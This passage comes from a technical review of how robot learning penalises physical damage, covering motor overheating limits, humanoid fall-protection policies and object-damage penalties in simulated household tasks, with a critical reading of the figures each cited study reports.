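The researchers set a maximum of 80 °C. A penalty that applied only above 80 °C would come too late, since the torque that caused the heating came earlier. A single command also barely changes the temperature: at 3 newton-metres, the heating term adds about 0.07 °C between one command and the next. The rate of heating, however, responds to torque immediately. Müller and colleagues therefore limit the rate:

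dT/dt ≤ γ(80 − T)

This is a control barrier condition. The closer the motor gets to 80 °C, the more slowly it may warm, and above 80 °C it must cool. A motor that started below 80 °C and always met the condition would never exceed 80 °C. In training, the robot is only penalized in proportion to how far each neck motor breaks the condition, so the motors are not guaranteed to stay within the limit.

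The coefficient γ (gamma) must be small enough that the condition never requires more cooling than is physically possible. The researchers limited the temperatures used in the policy's input and the reward to between 70 and 85 °C, so the condition is hardest to meet at 85 °C. With no torque, a motor at that temperature cools at 0.038 × (85 − 43.94) = 1.56 °C per second. The condition requires cooling of at least 5γ °C per second, so γ can be at most 1.56 / 5 = 0.312, the value they used. With a larger γ, the robot would be penalized at 85 °C even with the motor switched off.

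The table shows what the condition allows with the published constants.

| Motor temperature | Fastest warming allowed | Highest torque allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 70 °C | 3.12 °C per second | 3.3 N m |
| 75 °C | 1.56 °C per second | 2.7 N m |
| 80 °C | 0 | 1.9 N m |
| 85 °C | −1.56 °C per second | 0 |

On a ten-minute recording that the researchers had not used for fitting, the model's temperature predictions were off by 1.87 °C on average. They then had the real robot look upward and slowly turn its head from side to side. Without the heating penalty, the motor that tilts the neck reached 100 °C within 40 seconds, and they stopped the test to avoid damage. With the penalty, the robot used less torque well before the motor got hot, while following the animation almost as closely. Near 80 °C it moved its head towards a more level position, which took extra torque at first but less afterwards.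 After an hour of the same motion, the motor averaged 77.3 °C over the final minute and the joints were off their targets by an average of 0.14 radians, or 8 degrees.

The real Olaf has temperature sensors in its motors, and its policy receives their readings. During training, the simulator models how the temperature changes over time, so the policy can learn which movements will overheat the motor later. The deployed policy can also respond if the motor is hotter than expected, whereas the hopping robot's policy had no reading of the load on its gears.

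### Heating models for larger robots

Qian, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Thermal-Aware Locomotion Policies for an Electrically-Actuated Quadruped Robot*, used the same barrier condition on a four-legged Unitree A1. They modelled heat flowing between all 12 motors and the onboard computer, since closely packed motors warm one another. With 3 kilograms on its back, the real robot overheated after about 7 minutes when trained without the penalty, but walked for about 27 minutes, until the battery ran out, when trained with it. The tests took place outdoors, and the motors did not start at the same temperatures.

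Wan, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *Learning to Balance Motor Thermal Safety and Quadrupedal Locomotion Performance*, a later paper from the same laboratory, that such a policy may walk too cautiously even when its motors are cool. They therefore kept an ordinary walking policy and trained a second one to correct its commands. Training penalizes the second policy for each correction and for warming a motor that is already hot, which discourages corrections while the robot is cool. With this method, the A1 walked for over 13 minutes on several kinds of terrain, compared with about 5 minutes for the ordinary policy.

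Temperature is hard to learn from because training episodes are short. Ségas, Opra and colleagues (2026), in *From Temperature-Limited to Battery-Limited Legged Locomotion*, calculate that an extra 10 watts of heat in a motor of the four-legged Unitree Go2 warms that motor by only half a degree in 20 seconds, but raises the temperature it eventually settles at by about 20 degrees. They therefore penalise the settling temperature. The calculation resembles the one for Olaf's neck, but it covers all 12 motors and the robot's body, and accounts for joint friction and cooling from the robot's movement. The penalty focuses on the hottest motors because one overheated motor is enough to shut the robot down.

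Carrying 5 kilograms on its back, the Go2 lasted 19 minutes under an ordinary policy and 174 minutes under the new one, when its battery ran out. In the second test, the hottest motor stayed 14 °C below the shutdown temperature, even though the room was 4 °C warmer than in the first. The robot had learned to walk on straighter legs, which need less torque to hold up the body.

A simple squared-torque penalty might have achieved much of this. In simulation with the same load, the hottest motor would settle at 131 °C with the ordinary policy, 80 °C with a strong squared-torque penalty and 72 °C with the new method. Shutdown occurs at about 86 °C. The endurance tests on the real robot did not include the squared-torque policy.

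The Go2's policy receives no temperature readings, so unlike Olaf's, it cannot change the robot's gait when a motor gets hot. Engineers can add heat protection outside the policy. In *Autonomous Track Racing with a Commercially Available Humanoid* (2026), the training penalises torque as a proxy for heat, and a separate program on the robot monitors the temperature of the motor electronics. The program starts to lower the speed limit above 120 °C and commands a stop at 127 °C, just below the robot's automatic cutoff at 130 °C.

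Simple heating models are less reliable for short, heavy loads. *RAIPAL* (2026) fits a model much like Olaf's to a humanoid arm and uses it to calculate how much torque each joint can sustain continuously. For brief overloads, it uses a different formula because the motor heats up faster than the heat can spread into the arm.

### Checking the result on hardware

Sound and temperature are easier to check on a real robot than the force inside a joint. A microphone records the noise that people hear, and a sensor in the motor measures the temperature that triggers a shutdown. Temperature also changes slowly enough for an ordinary sensor to follow. Robots have no sensor for the brief load on a gear tooth. Even forces outside the robot can be difficult to measure. Qian and colleagues compared the ground forces under their two policies only in simulation, because accurate three-dimensional measurements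 are hard to get on the real robot.

A quieter footstep may not be much softer. Müller and colleagues expect their penalty to reduce wear on Olaf, but they measured sound and foot motion, not force. Wang and colleagues also fixed a sound meter to the Unitree G1's lower leg during their insole tests, which compared an ordinary policy with one trained to land softly.

| Terrain | Landing force | Peak noise |
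|---|---|---|
| Flat ground | 201 to 191 N | 90.6 to 66.5 dB |
| Stepping up onto a platform | 695 to 356 N | 110.1 to 83.0 dB |

The noise fell by similar amounts on flat ground (24 decibels) and on the platform (27 decibels), but the force fell by only 5% on flat ground and by almost half on the platform. An engineer measuring only noise would have missed this difference.

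## Humanoid robots that learn to fall with less damage

A humanoid robot is tall and heavy and stands on two small feet, so it sometimes falls even with a good walking policy. A fall can bring any part of the body down on the floor, including the delicate hands and the cameras in the head. In *SafeFall*, Meng and colleagues added two neural networks to the Unitree G1, a humanoid 1.3 metres tall that weighs about 35 kilograms. The first, a fall predictor, runs alongside the ordinary walking policy. When it detects a fall that the robot can no longer prevent, the second, a protective policy, takes over to minimize the damage.

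### Predicting a fall

The predictor receives the body's tilt and rotation and the angle and speed of every joint, and 50 times a second it classifies the robot as safe or falling. Meng and colleagues got data by simulating 81,920 runs of a walking robot, disturbing each run with up to three problems at once, such as a push, a slip, a trip, a noisy sensor or a delay.

Labelling these runs is difficult because a stumble turns into a fall gradually. The researchers labelled the first two-thirds of each run as safe and the last moments before impact as falling, and excluded everything in between from training. The table shows how the result changes with when the falling label starts.

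| Falling label starts | False alarms, share of safe readings | Warning before impact |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s before impact | 0.04% | 0.29 s |
| 0.2 s before impact | 0.06% | 0.41 s |
| 0.4 s before impact | 0.16% | 0.70 s |

When they left no gap and labelled the whole last third as falling, the warning rose to 1.22 seconds, but so did the false alarms, to 4.1%. (The paper's text credits the 0.1-second version with 410 milliseconds of warning, which its own results give for the 0.2-second version.)

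The false alarm rates are per reading. At 50 readings a second, a rate of 0.06% would mean one false alarm every 33 seconds if they were evenly spread, which is far too many for a working robot. But the false alarms probably cluster in near-falls, which the researchers deliberately included in the simulated runs. On the real G1, the predictor raised no false alarms when researchers gave the robot pushes it could recover from.

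Acrobatics leave less warning before a fall. In *Continue, Abort, or Fall*, Ju, Liu and colleagues (2026) retrained SafeFall-style predictors on a simulated G1 doing front flips and got 0.21 to 0.32 seconds of warning. Their own predictor gave 0.42 seconds. It estimates whether the current policy will keep the robot from falling for the next second, rather than whether the whole attempt will end in a fall.

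### A different weight for each body part

The protective policy's reward contains three damage penalties. The contact penalty is

(1/N) Σ wᵢ [fᵢ − mᵢg]₊ + 0.3 max wᵢ [fᵢ − mᵢg]₊

where fᵢ is the contact force on body part i, mᵢg is that part's own weight, and N is the number of parts in contact. The plus sign means that negative values count as zero. The sensitivity wᵢ is 1,000 for parts such as the head and hands, 1 for the shins and shoulders, and 0.5 for the torso, thighs and elbows. Meng and colleagues based these values on how much each part costs to replace and how badly the robot needs it.

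If the robot lands on its torso with 2,000 newtons of force, not counting the torso's own weight, the weighted force is 1,000. The average is then also 1,000, the peak term adds 300, and the penalty is 1,300. If the robot spreads the same force equally over its torso and one thigh, each weighted force is 500 and the penalty falls to 650. If only its head touches the floor, even at 10 newtons, the penalty is 13,000. The weighting of 1,000 therefore works almost like a ban on landing on the head or hands.

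The average encourages the robot to spread the load, but the robot can also lower it by adding a light contact. If the torso takes the same 2,000 newtons while a thigh barely brushes the floor, N rises from 1 to 2 and the average halves. The peak term stays at 300, so the total penalty falls by about 38%, from 1,300 to 800, rather than by half.

The second penalty covers joint reaction force. It adds up the difference between the force in each joint and a threshold from the hardware specifications. As printed, the formula also penalises forces below the threshold, so a joint with no load at all would be expensive. Meng and colleagues presumably meant to count only the excess, as they do in the torque penalty:

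Σ [τᵢ / τ̄ᵢ − 1]₊

Here τᵢ is the torque on joint i from outside loads, excluding the torque its motor produces, and τ̄ᵢ is the motor's maximum rated torque. A joint rated for 50 newton-metres adds 120 / 50 − 1 = 1.4 if it receives 120 and nothing if it receives 40. The torque measured here is therefore more like the impact that broke the hopping robot's gear than the motor torque that Solo-12's policy had to limit.

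### Learning from an impact of a few milliseconds

The policy sends a command every 20 milliseconds, and a hard impact can end before the next command, so the robot has to act before impact to soften the landing. A warning of 0.4 seconds leaves time for about 20 commands. Most of these bring almost no penalty when the robot carries them out, but the impact then brings a very large penalty in a single step. The training procedure has to identify which of the 20 commands caused that penalty, using falls that also differ in starting pose, speed and direction.

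The main difficulty in learning to fall is that informative moments are rare. Discounting, the main problem in a long jump, matters less here because a penalty 20 steps away keeps 82% of its weight with a discount factor of 0.99. The critic helps because its privileged information lets it predict a hard landing, which gives the earlier commands a useful signal.

Meng and colleagues also kept the training episodes to 40 steps, or 0.8 seconds, covering only the fall and the impact. In a 10-second episode, the impact would take up only a few of 500 steps. Training still took 280 hours of graphics-processor time. For the first 128 hours, the robot had simplified collision shapes and started in random poses just above the floor. For the other 152, it had detailed shapes and started from states that the predictor had classified as falls. The second stage cut the average peak contact force from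 2,768 to 1,279 newtons, although some of that reduction may come from longer training.

Some groups use human examples to make learning to fall easier. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Soft Responsive Materials Enhance Humanoid Safety* that reinforcement learning without examples never produced a useful fall on their 42-kilogram humanoid. They then filmed a person in protective padding falling safely and trained the robot to imitate the movements. But Strauch, Müller and colleagues (2025) trained a falling policy without human examples in *Robot Crash Course*, a Disney Research study, in about 48 hours on one graphics card.

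### False contact forces

A falling robot folds up, twists and hits the floor with many parts at once, which exposes errors in the simulator. For example, a real robot's forearm and upper arm fit together exactly at the elbow, but their simulated collision shapes may overlap slightly. The solver treats the overlap as a collision and calculates a huge force to push the two parts apart. With a contact penalty, the robot would then learn to avoid certain elbow angles instead of hard landings.

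*SafeFall* leaves contact forces between neighbouring parts out of the contact penalty and relies on the joint reaction force to measure real loads there. This fully removes the error from false contact forces only if the simulator also stops applying them. Otherwise, the joint has to hold the two parts together against the false force, which adds to the joint reaction force.

The solver can calculate excessively large forces even when nothing is wrong with the shapes. Strauch and colleagues therefore clip contact forces at 10 kilonewtons during training. Their penalty uses the square of the force, so a false spike of 50 kilonewtons would count 2,500 times as much as a real impact of 1 kilonewton. Clipping reduces this to 100 times. It limits spikes from any cause, but the false penalty is still large and, like the cap on Olaf's footstep penalty, clipping penalizes all impacts above the limit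 equally.

Real impacts can exceed that limit. Wang, Zhang and colleagues dropped a rigid 5-kilogram weight from 1 metre and recorded the force 25,000 times a second. Without padding, the peak was 86.8 kilonewtons. The weight lands at 4.4 metres per second with a momentum of 22 newton-seconds. A simulator that stops it within one 5-millisecond step would calculate a force of only about 4.4 kilonewtons. A robot's shell and joints are less rigid than a solid weight, so the error in a simulated fall should be smaller, but simulated peak forces may still be far too low when hard parts hit hard floors.

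### SafeFall in simulation

Meng and colleagues tested the protective policy in over 5,000 simulated falls and compared it with three simpler reactions. In these, the robot kept running its walking policy, held an upright pose with its limbs close to its body, or switched to damping, in which the motors resist movement but do not hold a position. The forces and torques in the table are averages of the highest value in each fall.

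| Reaction | Contact force | Joint reaction force | Joint torque | Torque relative to rating | Contact with head or hands |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep walking | 4,036 N | 4,096 N | 613 N m | 12.45 | 99% |
| Hold a pose | 3,132 N | 3,064 N | 402 N m | 6.44 | 82% |
| Damping | 3,138 N | 2,844 N | 304 N m | 5.73 | 56% |
| *SafeFall* | 1,279 N | 1,361 N | 132 N m | 2.47 | 0.7% |

*SafeFall*'s headline result is a 68.3% cut in peak contact force compared with a robot that keeps trying to walk while it falls, which is the worst reaction in the table. Damping is a fairer comparison because any engineer can switch it on without training a new policy. Compared with damping, *SafeFall* cuts peak contact force by 59% (1 − 1,279 / 3,138). The cut in joint reaction force falls from 66.8% to 52%, and the cut in torque falls from 78.4% to 57%.

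These are still large improvements, and they held up when the researchers combined the protective policy with a different walking policy and a retrained predictor. In that test, the peak contact force was half of what it was with damping. But the contact force varies widely between falls, with a standard deviation of 1,008 newtons around an average of 1,279, so some falls are still much harder than average.

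The torque on the worst joint also averages 2.47 times its rating. Meng and colleagues consider this safe because motors can usually tolerate three to five times their rated torque briefly. They didn't check this by loading the G1's joints to failure, and a fall that produces much more torque than average could exceed that margin.

### SafeFall on the real G1

The researchers pushed the real robot from several directions, made it step off a 30-centimetre platform, and tripped it while it ran at 3 metres per second. It braced on its elbows and flipped its hands upwards, away from the floor. The researchers measured impact only with motion capture, which tracks the body with high-speed cameras. The largest impulse over any 100 milliseconds was 286.1 newton-seconds with *SafeFall*, 22.1% lower than the 367.1 with damping.

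Meng and colleagues say this matches the simulation, where the impulse fell by 18%, from 220.4 to 180.7 newton-seconds. The percentages are similar, but they are for different quantities. Meng and colleagues define the simulated impulse as the largest in a single time step. If a step lasts 5 milliseconds, as it does for the joint controllers, 180.7 newton-seconds is an average force of 36,000 newtons, or 28 times the average peak on any one body part. The simulated figure therefore probably covers a longer interval than the definition states.

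The measured values are also surprisingly high. An impulse of 286 newton-seconds would change a 35-kilogram robot's speed by 8 metres per second, but an object dropped from the robot's full height lands at only 5. The researchers may have added up the momentum changes of separate body parts. The ratio between the two controllers is more trustworthy than either value because the same method produced both.

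The motion-capture measurement supports the claim that the real robot loses its momentum less abruptly with *SafeFall* than with damping, and the videos show the robot protecting its head and hands. The measurement doesn't test the cut in peak force, because the same impulse over 100 milliseconds can come with different peaks. Motion capture also can't separate the load on a hip joint from the load on the torso's shell. The evidence for the 59% cut in contact force and the 52% cut in joint reaction force therefore comes only from simulation.

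### Landing softly in a chosen pose

Disney's robot is smaller, at 84 centimetres and 16.2 kilograms, and its falls also have to look good. In *Robot Crash Course*, a user chooses the robot's final pose, perhaps because an artist likes it or because the robot can easily stand up from it. The reward penalises contact forces, sudden acceleration of the body, and distance from the chosen pose. The pose penalty starts at zero and grows smoothly during the fall, so reducing the impact takes priority at first.

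Strauch and colleagues set the weights according to what had broken in earlier experiments: 4 for the head, 3 for the shoulders, 2 for the elbows, and 1 for the pelvis and legs. Because the formula squares the product of weight and force, the penalty for a given force is 16 times as large on the head as on the pelvis. These weights allow compromises that *SafeFall* practically rules out. A 500-newton blow to the head incurs the same penalty as a 2,000-newton blow to the pelvis, whereas in *SafeFall* 1 newton on the head is penalized as much as 2,000 newtons on the torso.

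When the researchers raised the weight on contact force, the simulated impacts became softer but the joints ended up further from their targets. They chose a weight of 200 as a reasonable compromise between a soft landing and an exact pose.

In another simulated test, the researchers varied the part weights. They treated the back of the pelvis as a battery pack and compared a policy that gave the battery a weight of 5 with one that gave every part a weight of 1.

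| | Battery weight 1 | Battery weight 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Median peak force on the battery | 36 N | 0 N |
| 95th-percentile force on the battery | 3,322 N | 811 N |
| Average joint error at the end | 0.32 rad (18°) | 0.42 rad (24°) |

Only one fall in 20 exceeds the 95th percentile force, so the weight protected the battery even in bad falls, but it made the pose less accurate. The median of zero means the battery stayed off the floor in at least half of the falls. The comparison covers only the battery, so other parts may have been hit harder instead.

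In the hardware trials, the researchers pushed the robot over with a stick and had it land in ten artist-designed poses. One robot went through all the trials with no noticeable damage. This is encouraging, but they measured no forces and did not let the robot fall without the policy for comparison. If there was one fall per pose, the result is also weak statistically, because a robot with a 26% chance of damage per fall would still get through ten falls without damage about 5% of the time. The robot's small size also makes it easier to protect, since its mass times its height, and therefore the energy of a fall, is about 30% of the G1's.

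### Bent arms, human poses and stairs

Two other 2025 studies trained the G1 to fall. In *Discovering Self-Protective Falling Policy for Humanoid Robot via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Shi, Lyu and Wang (2025) first rewarded the robot directly for bracing with its arms. It learned to push its arms straight against the ground, which would probably have broken the joints of a real robot. The researchers then penalised contact forces, excessive torque and joints that hit the end of their range. With these penalties, the robot learned to bend its arms into a triangle that holds up its upper body and spreads the load over several joints.

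Shi and colleagues tested this policy in 162 simulated situations, with different pushes, walking speeds and failed motors. It produced lower contact forces than letting the robot go limp, holding its default pose or running its ordinary policy. As in *SafeFall*, the ordinary policy did worse than holding the default pose, which is another reason not to use it as the main comparison. However, the triangle made some joints hit their end stops slightly harder than when the robot held still. The evidence from the real G1 is pictures and videos of the robot bracing itself in the same way.

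Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unified Humanoid Fall-Safety Policy from a Few Demonstrations*, trained one policy to fall and get up again. They took a few key poses from five recordings of people falling, and the robot learned how to move between them. The reward also penalises collisions, changes in momentum, and yank, the rate at which a force changes. Yank is useful for falls because it distinguishes a sudden blow from a steady push of the same force.

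In simulation, the finished system had lower acceleration and impulse at the robot's base than a limp robot or one that only followed the key poses. The peak force inside the joints hardly changed, from 41.9 newtons with the key poses alone to 41.0 after training with the damage penalties, with a standard deviation of about 20. *SafeFall* reports a joint reaction force of 1,361 newtons on the same type of robot, so the two papers cannot be measuring the same thing.

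Xu and colleagues counted how often the real G1 got up. It succeeded in 10 of 10 attempts on a mat and 8 of 10 on a slippery surface, compared with 10 of 10 and 7 of 10 using the manufacturer's controller. These counts don't measure damage, because a robot can get up after a damaging blow.

In *Unified Perceptive Fall Safety for Humanoids*, a later study from the same university, Azulay, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave the G1 a depth camera to help it fall safely on stairs and platforms, where *SafeFall* does not work reliably. In five real trials per situation, they compared it with a version without vision. In sideways falls and diagonal falls towards stairs, the robot without vision sometimes stood up again after hitting its upper body in an unsafe way. The robot with vision recovered more often without such contact. They measured contact force only in simulation, where the average peak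 was 2.0 kilonewtons, compared with 2.4 for a variant that processed the terrain and the target pose separately.

### Separate policies for the task and the fall

*SafeFall* applies its penalties only to a policy whose single task is to fall well. Engineers could instead add them to the reward for the main task, as in the earlier walking and soccer cases. Ju and colleagues tried both approaches on a simulated G1 that attempted front flips under random disturbances.

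Training a single policy from scratch with the damage penalties failed because the humanoid cut the flip short or did not attempt it, much like the quiet robot dog that stood still. The researchers then started from a policy that could already flip and tried eight different weights for the damage penalties. The best version hit its head in 24.0% of attempts, compared with 27.7% for the original policy, and completed 61.9% of the flips.

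With separate policies, the robot flips until a fall is predicted. It then tries to land on its feet, and switches to a protective fall only if a feet-first landing is likely to fail. This system hit its head in 1.6% of attempts and completed 59.6% of the flips. Most of the gain is in protecting the head and hands and in avoiding falls. In the falls that still happened, the median peak force on the body, excluding the feet, was only 14% lower than with the original policy.

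Ju and colleagues also tested their policies on a real humanoid, the LimX Oli, during side flips. When they triggered the protective fall by hand, it kept the head and hands safe in 12 of 16 trials. The policy for landing on the feet worked in 17 of 19 trials. They did not measure impact forces on the robot.

### Impact pressure measured on a real humanoid

Sensors for falls are harder to build than sensors for footsteps. *TactileStep* (Wang et al.) used sensor insoles on a walking G1, but these cover only the feet. Larger force-sensing pads usually give 50 to 250 readings a second, too few to catch a peak that lasts less than a millisecond.

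Wang, Zhang and colleagues got around this with pressure film, a thin sheet with tiny capsules that burst under load and leave a red stain. The colour records the highest pressure at each point, however brief. They covered a 1.38-metre-tall PM01 humanoid with the film and let it fall with and without pads of a soft material that stiffens on impact.

| | Without pads | With pads |
|---|---|---|
| Median impact pressure | 19.5 MPa | 11.3 MPa |
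| Area above 10 MPa | 674.8 cm² | 142.6 cm² |
| Falls before serious damage | 1 to 3 | none in more than 30 |

The film does not register pressures below 10 megapascals (1,000 newtons per square centimetre), so the median with pads probably leaves out most of the surface and understates the improvement. The area above 10 megapascals, which fell by 79%, is a better measure. In a separate test with film on the floor under the robot's torso, the highest pressure fell from 122.8 to 71.6 megapascals.

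This is much stronger evidence than a video or a count of recoveries, and the difference in broken robots agrees with it. But the robot fell passively in both conditions, so the comparison tests only the pads. The researchers also trained a policy to land on the padded parts, rewarding it for touching the floor with parts such as the forearms. Imitating human movements probably kept the robot from bracing with straight arms the way Shi and colleagues' robot did. The researchers report that the learned falls caused no structural damage, but they give no film measurements comparing these falls with passive ones.

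Wang, Zhang and colleagues simulated 1,300 falls in MuJoCo from pushes, power cuts, trips and slips, and mapped the contact forces over the body. The hardest-hit areas, mainly the outer limbs, hips and sides of the torso, matched the damage on humanoids that the team had already scrapped. Engineers can use such simulations to decide which parts need a high penalty weight or a thick pad, even if the simulated peak forces are wrong.

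## Damage to objects in household tasks

If engineers reward a robot only for moving a box across a room, it will probably knock over a vase that stands on the shortest path. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Dario Amodei and colleagues, 2016) uses this example to introduce side effects, the unwanted changes a robot causes while pursuing its goal. Engineers can add a penalty for knocking over the vase, but the paper warns that they may not be able to identify and penalise every disruption.

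The paper's alternative is to penalise change in general, or to limit the total change the robot may make. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments by Jan Leike and colleagues, also favours a general rule, because listing every safety constraint takes a lot of work and the list fails in situations nobody foresaw. One version of the rule penalises only changes that the robot can't undo. General rules also have a drawback, because a robot has to change a room to tidy it, and most of those changes are harmless.

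### Vases, moved objects and safety violations

OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), a set of simulated training tasks, included vases from the start. In the paper that introduced it, *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei expected training to shift to real robots because the real world is so hard to simulate. They therefore wanted robots that avoid accidents even while learning. In the middle level of one task, according to a copy of the project's instructions on Ecosyste.ms, the scene contains a vase but there is no penalty for hitting it. The hardest level adds vases that the robot has to avoid. Its successor, *Safety Gymnasium*, describes vases as static and fragile and says robots should avoid touching or displacing them. A penalty for touching is easy to calculate, but it is the same for a light brush as for a blow that would shatter the vase.

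Ni, Ehsani and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Disturbance-Free Visual Mobile Manipulation*, penalised movement instead of contact. Their simulated robot had to fetch an object in a furnished home and carry it to a given place. With the ordinary reward it succeeded in 82.7% of trials, but in only 35.5% without moving anything else. In one example it pushed a toaster and a coffee maker off the counter while delivering a pot. The researchers changed the reward to

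r′ = r + λ (dₜ₋₁ − dₜ)

where dₜ is the total distance of all other objects from their starting positions at step t, and λ is 15. Pushing a toaster 0.4 metres away costs 15 × 0.4 = 6, and pushing it back earns 6. Because of discounting the refund is slightly smaller. With the paper's discount factor of 0.99, a refund 20 steps later is worth 4.9. The robot can therefore move a chair out of its way and put it back at little cost, and the trained robots did something like this in about 5% of trials.

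When the penalty applied from the start of training, the robot succeeded in under 10% of trials in 16 of 20 training runs. It usually picked up the object, collected the reward for that, and ended the trial before it could disturb anything. Ni and colleagues then trained the robot without the penalty at first and added it later, a schedule similar to the quiet robot dog's.

| Training method | Success | Success without disturbance |
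|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | 82.7% | 35.5% |
| Penalty from the start | 18.0% | 10.5% |
| Penalty added later | 80.1% | 46.5% |
| Lagrangian constraint, better of two settings | 30.8% | 15.2% |

The distance an object moves is a rough proxy for harm. A robot gets the same penalty for dropping a vase 0.9 metres to the floor as for sliding a toaster 0.9 metres along the counter. It can remove most of the penalty for the vase by putting the pieces back. It gets no penalty for squeezing a vase until it cracks, as long as the vase doesn't move.

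*SafeVLA* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2025) applied safety costs to a vision-language-action model, a large neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot commands. The paper defined five kinds of violation in simulated homes: getting stuck or colliding repeatedly in tight corners, hitting obstacles that the robot saw earlier but no longer sees, damaging fragile items near the target, knocking down precariously placed objects, and touching dangerous equipment such as a hot stove. Each violation adds 1 to the safety cost. When a violation unfolds over several steps, the cost is assigned to the last step, even if the mistake came much earlier.

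The researchers then trained the model with a Lagrangian constraint on these costs. Summed over three tasks, the average cost fell by 83.58% compared with a model trained only for success, and success rose slightly. Most of the total comes from one task, finding and fetching an object, where the cost fell from 43.4 to 8.1 per trial. The constraint worked much better here than it did for Ni and colleagues, possibly because this model could already do the tasks before safety training began. A flat cost of 1 covers more kinds of accident than a distance does, but it is the same for a chipped mug as for a smashed television.

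### A health score for every object

Balaji and colleagues built *OopsieVerse* to estimate the harm itself. It consists of 32 household tasks and DamageSim, an add-on that calculates damage. DamageSim works in the simulators OmniGibson (which runs on NVIDIA's Omniverse) and RoboCasa (which runs on MuJoCo).

Each rigid part of an object starts with a health of 100, and the object's health equals that of the part with the lowest health. A cabinet with one ruined door has a health of 0 even if the rest is untouched. DamageSim subtracts any new damage at every step and never restores health, so putting a broken vase back does not reverse the penalty.

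DamageSim calculates mechanical damage from the contact forces on each part. It splits every force into a component along the line of the part's acceleration and a component at right angles to it, then adds up the sizes of each kind to get two sums, F∥ and F⊥. When a falling egg hits a counter, the counter's push and the egg's acceleration both point up, so the force is added to F∥. When two fingers squeeze the egg from the sides while lifting it, the squeezing forces are at right angles to the acceleration and are added to F⊥. Because DamageSim adds sizes, two fingers that each press with 10 newtons from opposite sides produce an F⊥ of 20 newtons, even though their net force is zero.

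The two sums give a load, and the load gives the damage:

load = α F∥ + β F⊥

damage = Λ × max(load − E, 0)

The engineer chooses four numbers for each object. α is the weight given to impacts, β is the weight given to steady squeezing, E is the load at which damage begins, and Λ is the damage per unit of load above E. A paper cup, for example, survives a drop better than a squeeze, so its β should be larger than its α.

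The split is unreliable when an object is held still. It depends only on the direction of the acceleration, not its size, and an object at rest has almost no acceleration, so numerical noise can determine the direction. If the noise points along the squeeze, the whole force moves from F⊥ to F∥. For a plate, with α = 1 and β = 0.5, this would double the load from the same grip.

### One impact on an egg and a pan

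Balaji and colleagues publish settings for a plate and a wineglass but not for an egg or a pan, so the values in this example are illustrative. A robot grips each object with 5 newtons per finger and sets it down too fast. For one 5-millisecond step, the counter pushes up on the object with 40 newtons, so F∥ is 40 newtons and F⊥ is 10 newtons.

| | Egg | Pan |
|---|---|---|
| α, β | 1, 0.5 | 1, 0.5 |
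| Load | 40 + 5 = 45 | 40 + 5 = 45 |
| Threshold E | 25 | 200 |
| Damage per unit, Λ | 3 | 0.1 |
| Damage | 3 × 20 = 60 | 0 |
| Health afterwards | 40 | 100 |

With a penalty weight of 2, the reward falls by 120 points for the egg and does not change for the pan. If the counter pushed ten times as hard, with 400 newtons, the reward for the pan would fall by 20.5 points.

With rigid contact and a 1-millisecond step, the same impact produces a force of 200 newtons and a load of 205. The egg takes 3 × 180 = 540 points of damage, over five times what is needed to destroy it, while the pan loses half a point.

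Damage from steady loads depends on the time step in a different way. The published formula subtracts damage once per step and has no term for how long a step lasts. With DamageSim's default settings (a threshold of 30, a Λ of 0.1, and an α and β of 1), an object under a steady load of 40 loses 1 point of health per step. Its health runs out after 100 steps, which take half a second with 5-millisecond steps but a tenth of a second with 1-millisecond steps.

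An object's own weight also counts towards its load, whereas *SafeFall* subtracts the weight of each body part. By the published formula, a 5-kilogram object with the default settings would lose 1.9 points per step while resting on a table, because the table pushes up on it with 49 newtons. Engineers therefore have to set a heavy object's threshold above its weight or exclude the object from damage tracking.

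### Heat and water

The formulas for heat and liquids also use thresholds. An object loses no health between a lower temperature limit and an upper one, T_hot. Above the upper limit, the damage at each step is

Λ × (T − T_hot)

and the formula for cold works the same way. A laptop has limits of −20 and 50 °C and a Λ of 0.1, so at 70 °C it loses 2 points per step. For liquids, the damage is

Λ × max(c − C, 0)

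where c is the number of simulated liquid particles touching the part and C is the number it tolerates. A laptop tolerates 20 particles and loses 5 points for each one above that. If 30 particles touch it, it loses 50 points per step and is ruined after two.

These formulas work only in OmniGibson, which simulates both temperature and fluids. OmniGibson gives each object a single temperature, so DamageSim can't represent a laptop with one scorched corner.

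### Training with the damage penalty

Balaji and colleagues tested the penalty on three tasks, including the one in which the robot first learned to drop the plate. Safe completion again means that every object's health stayed above 95.

| Task | Starting point | Safe completion before | Safe completion after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a cereal box on a shelf | Policy that imitates people | 13% | 33% |
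| Move a glass of water | Policy that imitates people | 20% | 100% |
| Put down a plate | No earlier training | Almost 0% | Over 80% |

The methods differed a lot. For the cereal box, the existing policy turns random noise into a movement. The researchers left it unchanged and trained a second network to choose the noise, which steers the robot towards some of the movements the policy can already produce. That probably limits how far the robot can improve. The shelf was also crowded with fragile items, including a wineglass and two bottles. If the percentages come from 30 trials each, as in the paper's imitation tests, safe completions rose from 4 to 10, and luck could explain part of the gain.

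For the glass of water, the researchers retrained the policy itself. The original policy had learned from 25 safe and 25 unsafe demonstrations, and it always completed the task but usually caused damage. The retrained policy controlled only the position of the hand, with the gripper held shut, so it had much less to learn. A trial also ended with a large penalty if any object's health reached zero.

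These results show that a robot can learn to avoid damage as DamageSim defines it. They do not test whether that definition is accurate, because the same formula supplied both the penalty and the final score. A policy can also learn to exploit errors in the simulated contacts. *ConCent* (Kim, Saito and colleagues, 2026) reports that policies trained by reinforcement learning in simulation often exploit such errors, and that these policies fail on a real robot.

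### GR00T in simulated kitchens

Balaji and colleagues also used DamageSim to test GR00T, a vision-language-action model from NVIDIA, without further training on the tasks. In this test, they counted a completion as safe only if DamageSim recorded no damage.

| Task | Completed | Completed safely |
|---|---|---|
| Open a door | 92% | 32% |
| Turn on a microwave | 92% | 12% |
| Open a microwave door | 92% | 4% |
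| Turn on a stove | 88% | 8% |
| Light firewood | 60% | 0% |
| Pick up a scrubbing brush | 28% | 8% |
| Move an object from counter to microwave | 20% | 20% |
| Attach a camera to a tripod | 8% | 4% |

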